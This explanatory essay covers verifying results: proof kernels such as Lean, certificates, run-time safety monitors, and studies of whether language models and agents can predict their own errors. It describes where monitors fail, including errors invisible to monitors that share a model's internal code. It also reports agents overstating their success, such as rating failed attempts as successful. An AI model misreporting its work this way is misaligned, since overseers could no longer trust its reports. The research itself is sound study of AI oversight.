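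Some checkers test a program's answer by running the program again on related inputs. Suppose a program decides whether two networks, G and H, are identical apart from the names of their points, and it answers that they differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its names and asks the program whether the result matches G. If G and H differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the coin chose G. If they are identical, the shuffled network looks the same whichever one the coin chose, so the program has only a 50% chance of giving the expected answer. After twenty rounds, a wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of passing every round, and the checker never has to compare the networks itself.

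### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning a certificate, which is evidence that its answer is right. For example, an acceptance test can check the length of a planned route, but not whether a shorter one exists. A certifying route planner would also return the shortest distance from the start to every town as its certificate.

Suppose the planner's route from A to D goes through B and C and is 9 km long. It gives the distances from A as 4 km for B, 7 km for C and 9 km for D. The checker goes through the map one road at a time, confirming that no road is shorter than the difference between the distances of the two towns it joins:

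| Road | Length | Difference in distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 km | 4 km |
| A to C | 8 km | 7 km |
| B to C | 3 km | 3 km |
| B to D | 6 km | 5 km |
| C to D | 2 km | 2 km |

Any route from A to D starts at 0 and ends at 9, and no road raises the number by more than its own length in kilometres, so no route can be shorter than 9 km. The checker doesn't search for routes, so a mistake in the planner's search method can't mislead it, but it does need the right map.

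Software developers have adopted certificates after embarrassing mistakes. In the early 1990s, LEDA, a library of algorithms, included a program that decided whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, received such a drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way. They changed the program to return either a drawing without crossing lines or a part of the network that makes one impossible.

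The palindrome checkers lacked this kind of evidence. A program's answer included no proof that it had added as few letters as possible, so even a correct checker missed the most common fault, which was adding more letters than necessary.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are certificates too, but a long one can take people months to check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, authors write each proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which must check every proof before Lean accepts it. The kernel applies fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, or on how confident the author was.

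Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The company's Claude model wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, far too many for a person to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a separate effort to produce such a proof, compiled the code on a machine with 96 processor cores. He reports in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that "it checks out".

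Errors can get through without such a check, as in OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 problems. A day later, the company withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Fortnow quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

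The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for Lean. All three came from one error, and since 55% of the papers had no Lean code, an error in a random paper would probably have been in one of those anyway. The stronger reason to trust the checked papers is that a working kernel would reject a step that depends on the wrong sign, because it doesn't follow from the steps before it.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

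A proof checker shows that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. For example, Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If an author accidentally restricted Fermat's theorem to exponents divisible by 4, the kernel would correctly accept a proof, even though Fermat himself could have proved that case. For Anthropic's proof, a comparison tool confirmed that the statement was identical to the one in Lean's main mathematics library, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. People maintain that library carefully, and the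 statement is short enough to read in a minute.

Xena reports that of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers who see that a paper "comes with Lean code" may think the code proves more than it does.

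GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a December result about four-dimensional spaces. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

Reading the statement can be a large job. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. They belong to a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence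 that no group is missing from the list, because a missing group would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries, because every simple group would still be on it.

If one AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, the same misunderstanding can affect both, much as a mistaken specification affects every program written from it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised papers, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

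### Can the kernel be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that the halving-and-tripling sequence from the Valladolid study always reaches 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the invalid proof passed. The kernel omitted a check that nanoda performed, but the version of nanoda used had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

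An honest proof would almost never run into two unrelated bugs by accident. But the fact that the bugs are unrelated gives much less protection if a person or an AI system is searching for a proof that exploits both. Nanoda's developers had fixed its bug a week before the kernel's bug became known. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to.

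Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He would prefer a smaller kernel with fewer built-in rules, and everything complicated constructed outside it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can help, although researchers had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them. The two proposals are compatible, since a smaller kernel would also make it easier to write a second checker.

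Developers can also prove that a checker is correct. Lean now includes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's source code, but it assumes that the set theory used to model Lean's logic is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A compiler bug could still introduce errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language with a different compiler. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

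With these precautions, an error in the kernel is a much smaller worry than an error in the statement. Dozens of checkers can test the same proof, but they all test it against the same statement. If that statement is not what the author meant, they will all accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

### Simple monitors for complex controllers

A robot or an aircraft can't supply a proof with every movement, but a simple monitor can sometimes guarantee that it stays safe. Lui Sha argued against dividing a budget among three versions of a program. He favoured the Simplex architecture, which he and his colleagues had developed in the 1990s. In this design, a complex controller normally runs the machine, while a much simpler one, which engineers can analyse completely, stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

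Suppose an AI planner drives a delivery robot towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the monitor checks the distance every 0.2 seconds. The robot can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake at 5. In the worst case, the planner accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The robot then covers 2.06 metres, reaches 10.6 metres per second and needs another 10.6² / (2 × 5) = 11.24 metres to stop. If the wall is more than 13.3 metres away, the monitor can safely leave the planner in charge until the next check, and otherwise it brakes the robot.

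The monitor doesn't judge whether the planner's decisions are sensible, so it doesn't matter what mistakes the planner makes or how often. Comparing two planners is different, because both might fail to recognise the wall as an obstacle.

The guarantee depends on the physical assumptions. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot that starts to brake at the last permitted moment will hit the wall at about 7.5 metres per second. The monitor also needs a correct distance, and if it gets this from the planner's camera system, the two can fail together. Even a correct monitor can't ensure that the robot reaches its destination, because the robot could stop in front of a harmless plastic bag every day and still satisfy the guarantee.

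Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International describes it for aircraft in its standard F3269. Developers put a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, which they can certify, around a function that may be too complex to certify in the usual way. The proof of safety then depends on the simpler parts, including the choice of safe limits.

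Recovery is harder in the air, because an aircraft can't just stop. A needless recovery can also be dangerous, as it was on Qantas flight 72, when the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening.

### Work that has no such check

All these checks need an exact description of a right or safe result, and a way to test for it that is easier than doing the work. Many tasks lack one or both. The best move in a chess position has an exact definition, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm it for most positions. A medical diagnosis may be factually right or wrong, but the evidence can arrive months later or not at all. People may not even agree on what would make a business plan or an essay correct.

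Parts of such work can still have sound checks. A computer can confirm that the figures in a business plan add up, or that a quotation in an essay appears in the book it cites, but it can't confirm in the same way that the plan is wise or that the quotation supports the argument. Mathematics has this problem too. Buzzard's own project on Fermat's Last Theorem includes a guide to help people explore the modern proof, and a kernel can't check whether readers will understand the guide.

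Someone who judges this kind of work has to rely on their own knowledge. Suppose a model summarises a long contract and leaves out a penalty clause because its wording makes it look harmless. To notice the omission, a judge has to read the contract and understand the clause, which is the same task the model got wrong. The judge has no random vector to multiply by and no certificate to inspect. The judge may be most likely to miss the clauses that are hardest to understand, and the judgement's value again depends on whether the judge and the model misread the same ones.

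## Can a learned model recognise its own errors in principle?

A model that summarises a contract is the most convenient judge of its own summary because it has already processed the contract, but it is also the judge most likely to misread the same clause. One valid argument shows that some errors are undetectable by any such self-check, however well built, though the argument rules out less than it first seems to.

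### When two inputs get the same code

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and later layers work from what earlier ones pass on. Researchers call such a list a representation, or code. One cheap kind of monitor reads the code in a late layer and estimates whether the model's answer is right. The case against it has three premises and a conclusion:

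1. The monitor reads nothing except the code.
2. Two inputs have the same code, and the model's answer is right for one and wrong for the other.
3. A monitor that receives the same code responds in the same way.
4. Therefore the monitor either warns about both answers, which includes a false alarm, or accepts both and misses an error.

Randomness doesn't help. If the monitor warns 30% of the time when it receives this code, it catches 30% of the errors and gives false alarms on 30% of the right answers. Among inputs that share a code, it is always true that

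P(warning | answer is wrong) = P(warning | answer is right)

Suppose a model answers questions about whether a shop is open. The shop is open in the daytime every day except Sunday, but the model's code keeps the time and drops the day.

| Input | Code | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00 | Daytime | Open | Open |
| Monday, 23:00 | Night | Closed | Closed |
| Sunday, 11:00 | Daytime | Open | Closed |
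| Sunday, 23:00 | Night | Closed | Closed |

A monitor that reads only the code can warn about daytime answers, night answers, both or neither. If it catches the mistake about Sunday morning, it must also give a false alarm about Monday morning. A larger or better-trained monitor would have the same four options.

The code is still useful. If questions come equally often from all seven days, the monitor can correctly assign 100% confidence to night answers and 86% (6/7) to daytime answers, but it can't identify which daytime answers are wrong.

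Training can push a network to represent different inputs in the same way. A network that tells cats from dogs does better if it ignores the background, and *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes ignoring irrelevant features as a strength of such networks. But ignoring features can also give an unfamiliar input the same representation as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse.

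van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested networks that sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They also showed the networks pictures of house numbers, for which all ten answers are wrong, and calculated an uncertainty score from each picture's code. One network was right on 93.6% of the ordinary photographs, but its score was higher for a random house number than for a random photograph only 49.8% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. When the researchers made the codes roughly preserve the distances between inputs, the figure was 95.9%. The constrained network also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not deserve all the credit. A second method without the constraint reached 87.6%, so training doesn't always cause a complete collapse.

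Errors on familiar subjects can be harder to detect. The name Barack Obama often appears near the word Chicago, and this association can lead a language model to say correctly that Obama lived in Chicago before becoming president, but also to say wrongly that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked two small language models 12,293 factual questions and trained monitors on the models' internal representations. For LLaMA-3-8B, the monitors ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 91 to 93% of the time when the error had little to do with the subject's name, but only 58 to 69% of the time when an association with the name drove the error.

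This is better than guessing, so the codes partly overlap. Some of the overlap comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as association-driven if the answer depended on the name more strongly than the average right answer did, which selects errors that resemble right answers. Such errors made up 16% of LLaMA's total, but 29% for the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about most.

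### Where the missing information may survive

The argument does not apply to a monitor that reads something besides the shared code. In the shop example, the day is still in the question, so a monitor that reads the question could learn to warn about Sundays.

The information may also survive in an earlier layer. An earlier layer as a whole contains at least as much information about the input as the later layers calculated from it, though perhaps in a form that a simple monitor can't use. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple monitor can predict from a model's internal state, before the model answers, whether the model will recall a fact correctly.

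A model's internal state can contain information that the model doesn't report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered a model's internal state and found that a simple monitor reading that state could detect the alteration, even though the information did not reach the model's own report. A model's poor account of itself therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

A second attempt can also bring back lost information. A language model can answer again with different random choices, or it can write out its reasoning, so that each step becomes part of the input for the next. If one of the steps is "Sunday is a day of rest", the day may then affect the answer. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that reasoning models similarly start by trying to solve a mathematics problem when asked how confident they are about it.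 This is a replication check, and it fails if both attempts contain the same mistake.

### One sample of evidence or two

How much a second judgement helps depends on how much it shares with the first. Fleming and Daw (2017) modelled this for people judging their own decisions in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, and the same mathematics applies to machines.

Suppose a person has to decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The true signal is −1 for left and +1 for right, and each is equally likely. The person receives a sample X, the signal plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and answers "right" if X is above zero. This answer is correct 84% of the time.

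In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same sample as the choice:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|))

A sample of 2 gives a confidence of 98%, and a sample of 0.05 gives 52%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, because if the evidence had favoured the other answer, the person would have chosen it. A computer program that picks the more probable of two answers and reports that probability has the same lower limit.

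First-order confidence is still informative because wrong choices tend to come from samples near zero. A random right choice therefore gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one about 80% of the time. But with only first-order confidence, a person could never conclude that a choice was probably wrong, whereas people often realise just after pressing a button that they pressed the wrong one.

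Fleming and Daw's second-order model explains this by adding a second sample. The first sample determines the choice, and the person bases their confidence on the second sample and the choice itself, much as they might judge somebody else's decision. The noise in the two samples has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the noise is unrelated and 1 if the samples are identical (assuming equal noise). The following figures assume a signal of 1 and a noise of 1 for both samples.

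| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong choices that the second sample contradicts | Right choices that it contradicts | Wrong choices with confidence below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second sample points in the correct direction 84% of the time in every row, so testing its accuracy alone would not show that its value as a monitor falls to zero as the correlation rises.

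A contradiction is not enough to show that a choice was wrong. The two samples are equally reliable, so when they point in opposite directions, each is equally likely to be wrong. Half of all contradictions are therefore false alarms. Fleming and Daw count an error as detected only if confidence falls below 50%, which requires stronger contrary evidence. At a correlation of 0, this criterion detects 57% of errors and wrongly rejects about 3% of correct choices.

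The model also predicts that people should judge themselves better after making a choice than before, because the choice carries information about the first sample. An experiment with anagrams found this effect, as did two more described in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*. However, Fleming and Daw mention a rival model in which people compare the second sample with fixed cut-offs. In that model, a higher correlation improves self-judgement because confidence follows the evidence behind the choice more closely.

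None of these experiments measures ρ inside an AI model. A confidence score calculated from the same final layer as the answer is close to the first-order case. A fresh attempt may lower the correlation, but researchers have to measure by how much.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless as a monitor. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. The score is perfectly calibrated because it matches the model's accuracy, but it doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers because every answer gets the same score.

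Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time, but gives its right answers a confidence of 60% and its wrong ones 50%. This model is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. If each model gives 1,000 answers and a person has time to check 200, the first model's scores don't help them choose which to check, and a random selection will contain about 40 of its 200 errors. Checking the second model's 200 lowest-scoring answers will find all of its errors.

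Poor calibration is much easier to repair. Anyone with a set of marked answers could relabel the second model's 60% as 100% and its 50% as 0%, but no relabelling can separate answers that all have the same score. In the first-order model, someone who thinks the noise is 0.5 when it is 1 will give a sample of 0.5 a confidence of 98% instead of 73%, but this mistake doesn't change the ranking of the choices.

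Studies of current models have reached different results on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about 88% of the time. But Moran and Whiting tested 20 models and found no significant evidence that stated confidence reflects a model's own particular abilities.

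### A gauge that confirms itself

Philosophers discuss a related problem about how anyone can learn that a source is reliable. Jonathan Vogel introduced it in 2000 with the case of Roxanne, whose car has a reliable fuel gauge. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge is right this time. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against the tank. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping.

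Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is reliable, so every step seems justified under the theory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable.

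Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects that Roxanne's method is a "no-lose investigation", meaning that she knows in advance it might support the gauge but could never count against it. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. The king learns nothing because he will hear the same sort of stories either way.

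The simplest reply is that Roxanne was wrong to trust the gauge on the first day. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) defends a version of this view, on which nobody should trust a source about anything without a prior reason to think it reliable. This rule is sensible for a fuel gauge but hard to satisfy for eyesight, because any reason to trust our eyes seems to depend on things we have seen. Applied strictly, it may leave us with no knowledge at all.

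Other philosophers let Roxanne trust each reading but reject a later step. Barnett answers that this leaves her in the odd position of being able to justifiably believe that the gauge had made no errors in ten days, but not that it was reliable. Another option is to accept her reasoning and say that it only fails to persuade someone who doubts the gauge. But Roxanne isn't arguing with a doubter, and she still seems to reach her conclusion too easily.

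Cohen proposed in 2010 that people can justify their trust in perception without relying on perception. On his proposal, someone can suppose that a card looks red, infer that it is red, and then conclude, without looking at any card, that if it looks red, it is red. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, objects that the experience of seeing red justifies the belief that the card is red, but merely supposing such an experience doesn't.

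These difficulties matter less for gauges and AI models than for eyesight, since people can check gauges and models in other ways. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum points out that philosophers have said very little about what would make the dipstick "independent". If she marked it by copying the gauge's readings, it would match the gauge however wrong the gauge was. A useful dipstick must be able to give a different reading when the gauge is wrong. For the same reason, a model's score on a test is little evidence that it is accurate if the model also wrote the answer key.

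A source can sometimes provide evidence against itself. If a parked car's fuel gauge reads "full" and then "empty" a minute later, something is probably wrong with the gauge. Asking a model the same question several times is therefore not entirely circular, because the answers may differ. This can expose guesses, but not a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### Learning from real outcomes

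The strongest argument that a model can recognise its own errors is that people can train its confidence on real outcomes. They mark thousands of its answers and train a monitor to predict the marks. This isn't bootstrapping, because the marks come from outside the model and can show that it is wrong. The marks also show how often each code leads to a wrong answer. If training can change the codes as well, the monitor may learn to keep information that the original model discarded, such as the day of the week.

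Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, added small trainable parts to ten fairly small language models. They trained each model to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, how likely it was to choose the right option. The additions changed the model's internal codes so much that the altered version could no longer answer the questions, which makes it more like a separate monitor built from the same model. On categories of question left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 when the researchers simply asked models without this training for an estimate.

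How well the training worked depended on how similar the new questions were to the training questions. On arithmetic questions that were left out of training but closely resembled those used in it, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. Its confidence could be low even when its answers were very consistent, so it had learned to recognise some errors that comparing its repeated answers would not expose.

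On the left-out medical questions, which covered different topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was lower, at 0.81. Confidence correlated more strongly, at 0.94, with the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency is a fairly good guide to accuracy, because a competent model usually gives the same answer when it is right. But on many medical questions the model almost always chose the same wrong option, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. This floor resembles the 50% limit in the first-order model, although the monitor could have produced any value from 0 to 100%.

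Models trained on arithmetic also fell back on consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. They compare this to knowing someone's taste in films, which is little help in predicting their taste in food. The study did not test larger models or models that write out their reasoning, and these might transfer more of what they learn. Even so, marked answers are direct evidence only about the kinds of question that people have marked. For example, a monitor trained on answers about the shop from an ordinary month could learn that the shop closes on Sundays, but not that it also closes on Christmas Day.

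## How well do current AI models predict their own success?

Research in 2022 suggested that language models could often predict which of their answers were right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers were well calibrated, but they became much less reliable when the last option was replaced with "none of the above".

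In a harder test, the models wrote their own answers and then estimated the probability that each was right. The answers they rated above 50% were right much more often than their answers overall. But every model judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from a model like itself.

The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, the largest model ranked a trivia question it could answer above one it couldn't 86% of the time. The figure was 93% for arithmetic but only 61% for completing stories. The predictions also changed with new information. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article containing the answer to a question about a rodeo hall of fame, the model's confidence rose from 18% to 78%.

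As models grew larger, their ability to evaluate their own answers seemed to improve even faster than the answers did, so Kadavath and colleagues hoped that models could help supervise themselves and each other. They also warned that models were less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. Models now work as agents on multi-step tasks, and studies of these agents have mostly supported the warning.

### Predicting success on longer tasks

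Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family.

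In a second experiment, the models received a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Half of the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

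Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already rank the contracts better than chance, and it did not get better at this. The ranking was of little use while the model accepted most contracts. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came from estimates that were too high.

The third experiment used 499 real software bugs, and the models estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Their ability to tell these tasks apart therefore improved at first but later fell below its starting level. Models trained to reason at length before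 answering did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to fix a software problem while other agents running the same model estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The estimating agents could read the code but not run it. The table gives the results for 100 difficult tasks. The last three columns show how often a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than chance.

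| Model | Success predicted after the attempt | Actual success | Ranking before the attempt | Ranking after it | Ranking after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

All three models were slightly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success before the attempt than after it, even though they had less information before. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution makes the judging agent more confident and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty.

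Estimates made during an attempt can become better calibrated without becoming more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point, much closer to the actual success rate of 27%. But over the course of the attempt, its confidence fell by 46 percentage points on tasks the agent went on to solve and by only 38 points on those it failed. The halfway estimates ranked successes above failures only 52% of the time, so they would hardly help anyone decide which attempts to stop.

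The last column comes from agents told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, the proposed fix added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer gave this fix, which failed, an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results.

Looking for bugs reduced GPT's average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 to 30 points. However, its confidence fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the search barely helped it tell them apart. Rescaling the original estimates reduced the gap to 1 point. The search seemed more useful for the other two models. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant.

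GLM-5.2, a more recent large model with public weights, was less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested it on two sets of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, and it overestimated its success by 13 and 15 points. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

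GLM-5.2's advantage comes partly from its high success rate, which leaves less room to overestimate. It solved 73% of the tasks in the easier set, so it could not have overestimated its success by more than 27 points. Its overestimates were 48% and 40% of the largest possible. By the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5's was 47% and Gemini 3 Pro's about 70%. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks differed and GLM-5.2 made its estimates before starting. It gives little reason to think that models have become much less prone to overestimating their success, as opposed to more successful.

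Qwen3.5-9B also had trouble recognising its own successes. When it chose the best of its 32 attempts at each task in the easier set, its choice was right 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. On one task from the harder set, only one of its 32 attempts had worked, but it rated 31 as successful.

### Training agents to predict the outcome

Agents can learn to make better predictions if training rewards accuracy. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step, the agent states its confidence c that the attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, part of its reward is

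1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rule makes honesty the best policy. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.35.

Training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the method. But much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Before training, its average confidence was about 48%, although only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 6% confidence at every step would be almost perfectly calibrated.

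Hathidara therefore also measured discrimination, meaning how often the agents gave higher confidence to steps from successful attempts than to steps from failed ones. In the first three steps, the trained agents did this 74 to 79% of the time, up from 69% before training. Among the 10% of early steps given the highest confidence, 56 to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The agents still completed about a fifth of their tasks, so learning to predict did not make them worse at those tasks.

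The improvement came from the agent learning to recognise tasks it usually fails, not attempts that were going wrong. When Hathidara compared several attempts at the same task, the untrained agent had higher early confidence in the successful ones 61% of the time. After training, the figure was between 59 and 66%, and no version improved measurably.

Such a signal could help someone decide which tasks to give an agent. It is much less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular result, because it mostly reflects the task's difficulty, which is the same for every attempt at it. In a second simulation, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell attempts apart during the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt.

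A model's internal state may still contain information about individual attempts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes monitors that read this state early in the model's reasoning, before it answers. Across different questions, the internal state added little information beyond each question's difficulty. But it helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which the stated confidence of Hathidara's agents mostly failed to do.

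### Does a model know more about itself than another model does?

If a model's confidence reflects only how hard a task is, another model could predict its success just as well. Researchers call information about a model "privileged access" if the model can use it but an outside observer can't. To test for it, they train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same records of that behaviour for both. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

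Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no such advantage for a model predicting its own success. They trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it could answer, and it was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's success, was right 78.2% of the time. When the two models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

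Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the past results of eight models. It predicted each model's success better than a predictor trained only on that model's results, and it outperformed Llama3-70B's own confidence by 2.4 percentage points.

This result is not conclusive, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Someone who knew only whether one model had answered correctly could therefore predict another's result about 80% of the time. This overlap can hide any information a model has about its own success that isn't available from other models.

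Ashuach and colleagues trained simple monitors to predict a model's success from either its own internal state or another model's. Across all questions, using the model's own state gave little or no advantage. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, monitors that read the model's own state did about 5% better on factual questions but still had no advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that each model's memory contains different facts, so its internal state can show whether it has retrieved the relevant fact.

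Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2022. They compared two models trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average confidence was about 6 points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other model could answer.

Testing only on questions where one model succeeds and the other fails puts the outside monitor at a disadvantage. The monitor has partly learned to predict that the first model will succeed when the other model does, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. The test is good evidence that private information exists, but it exaggerates how much that information would help in ordinary use.

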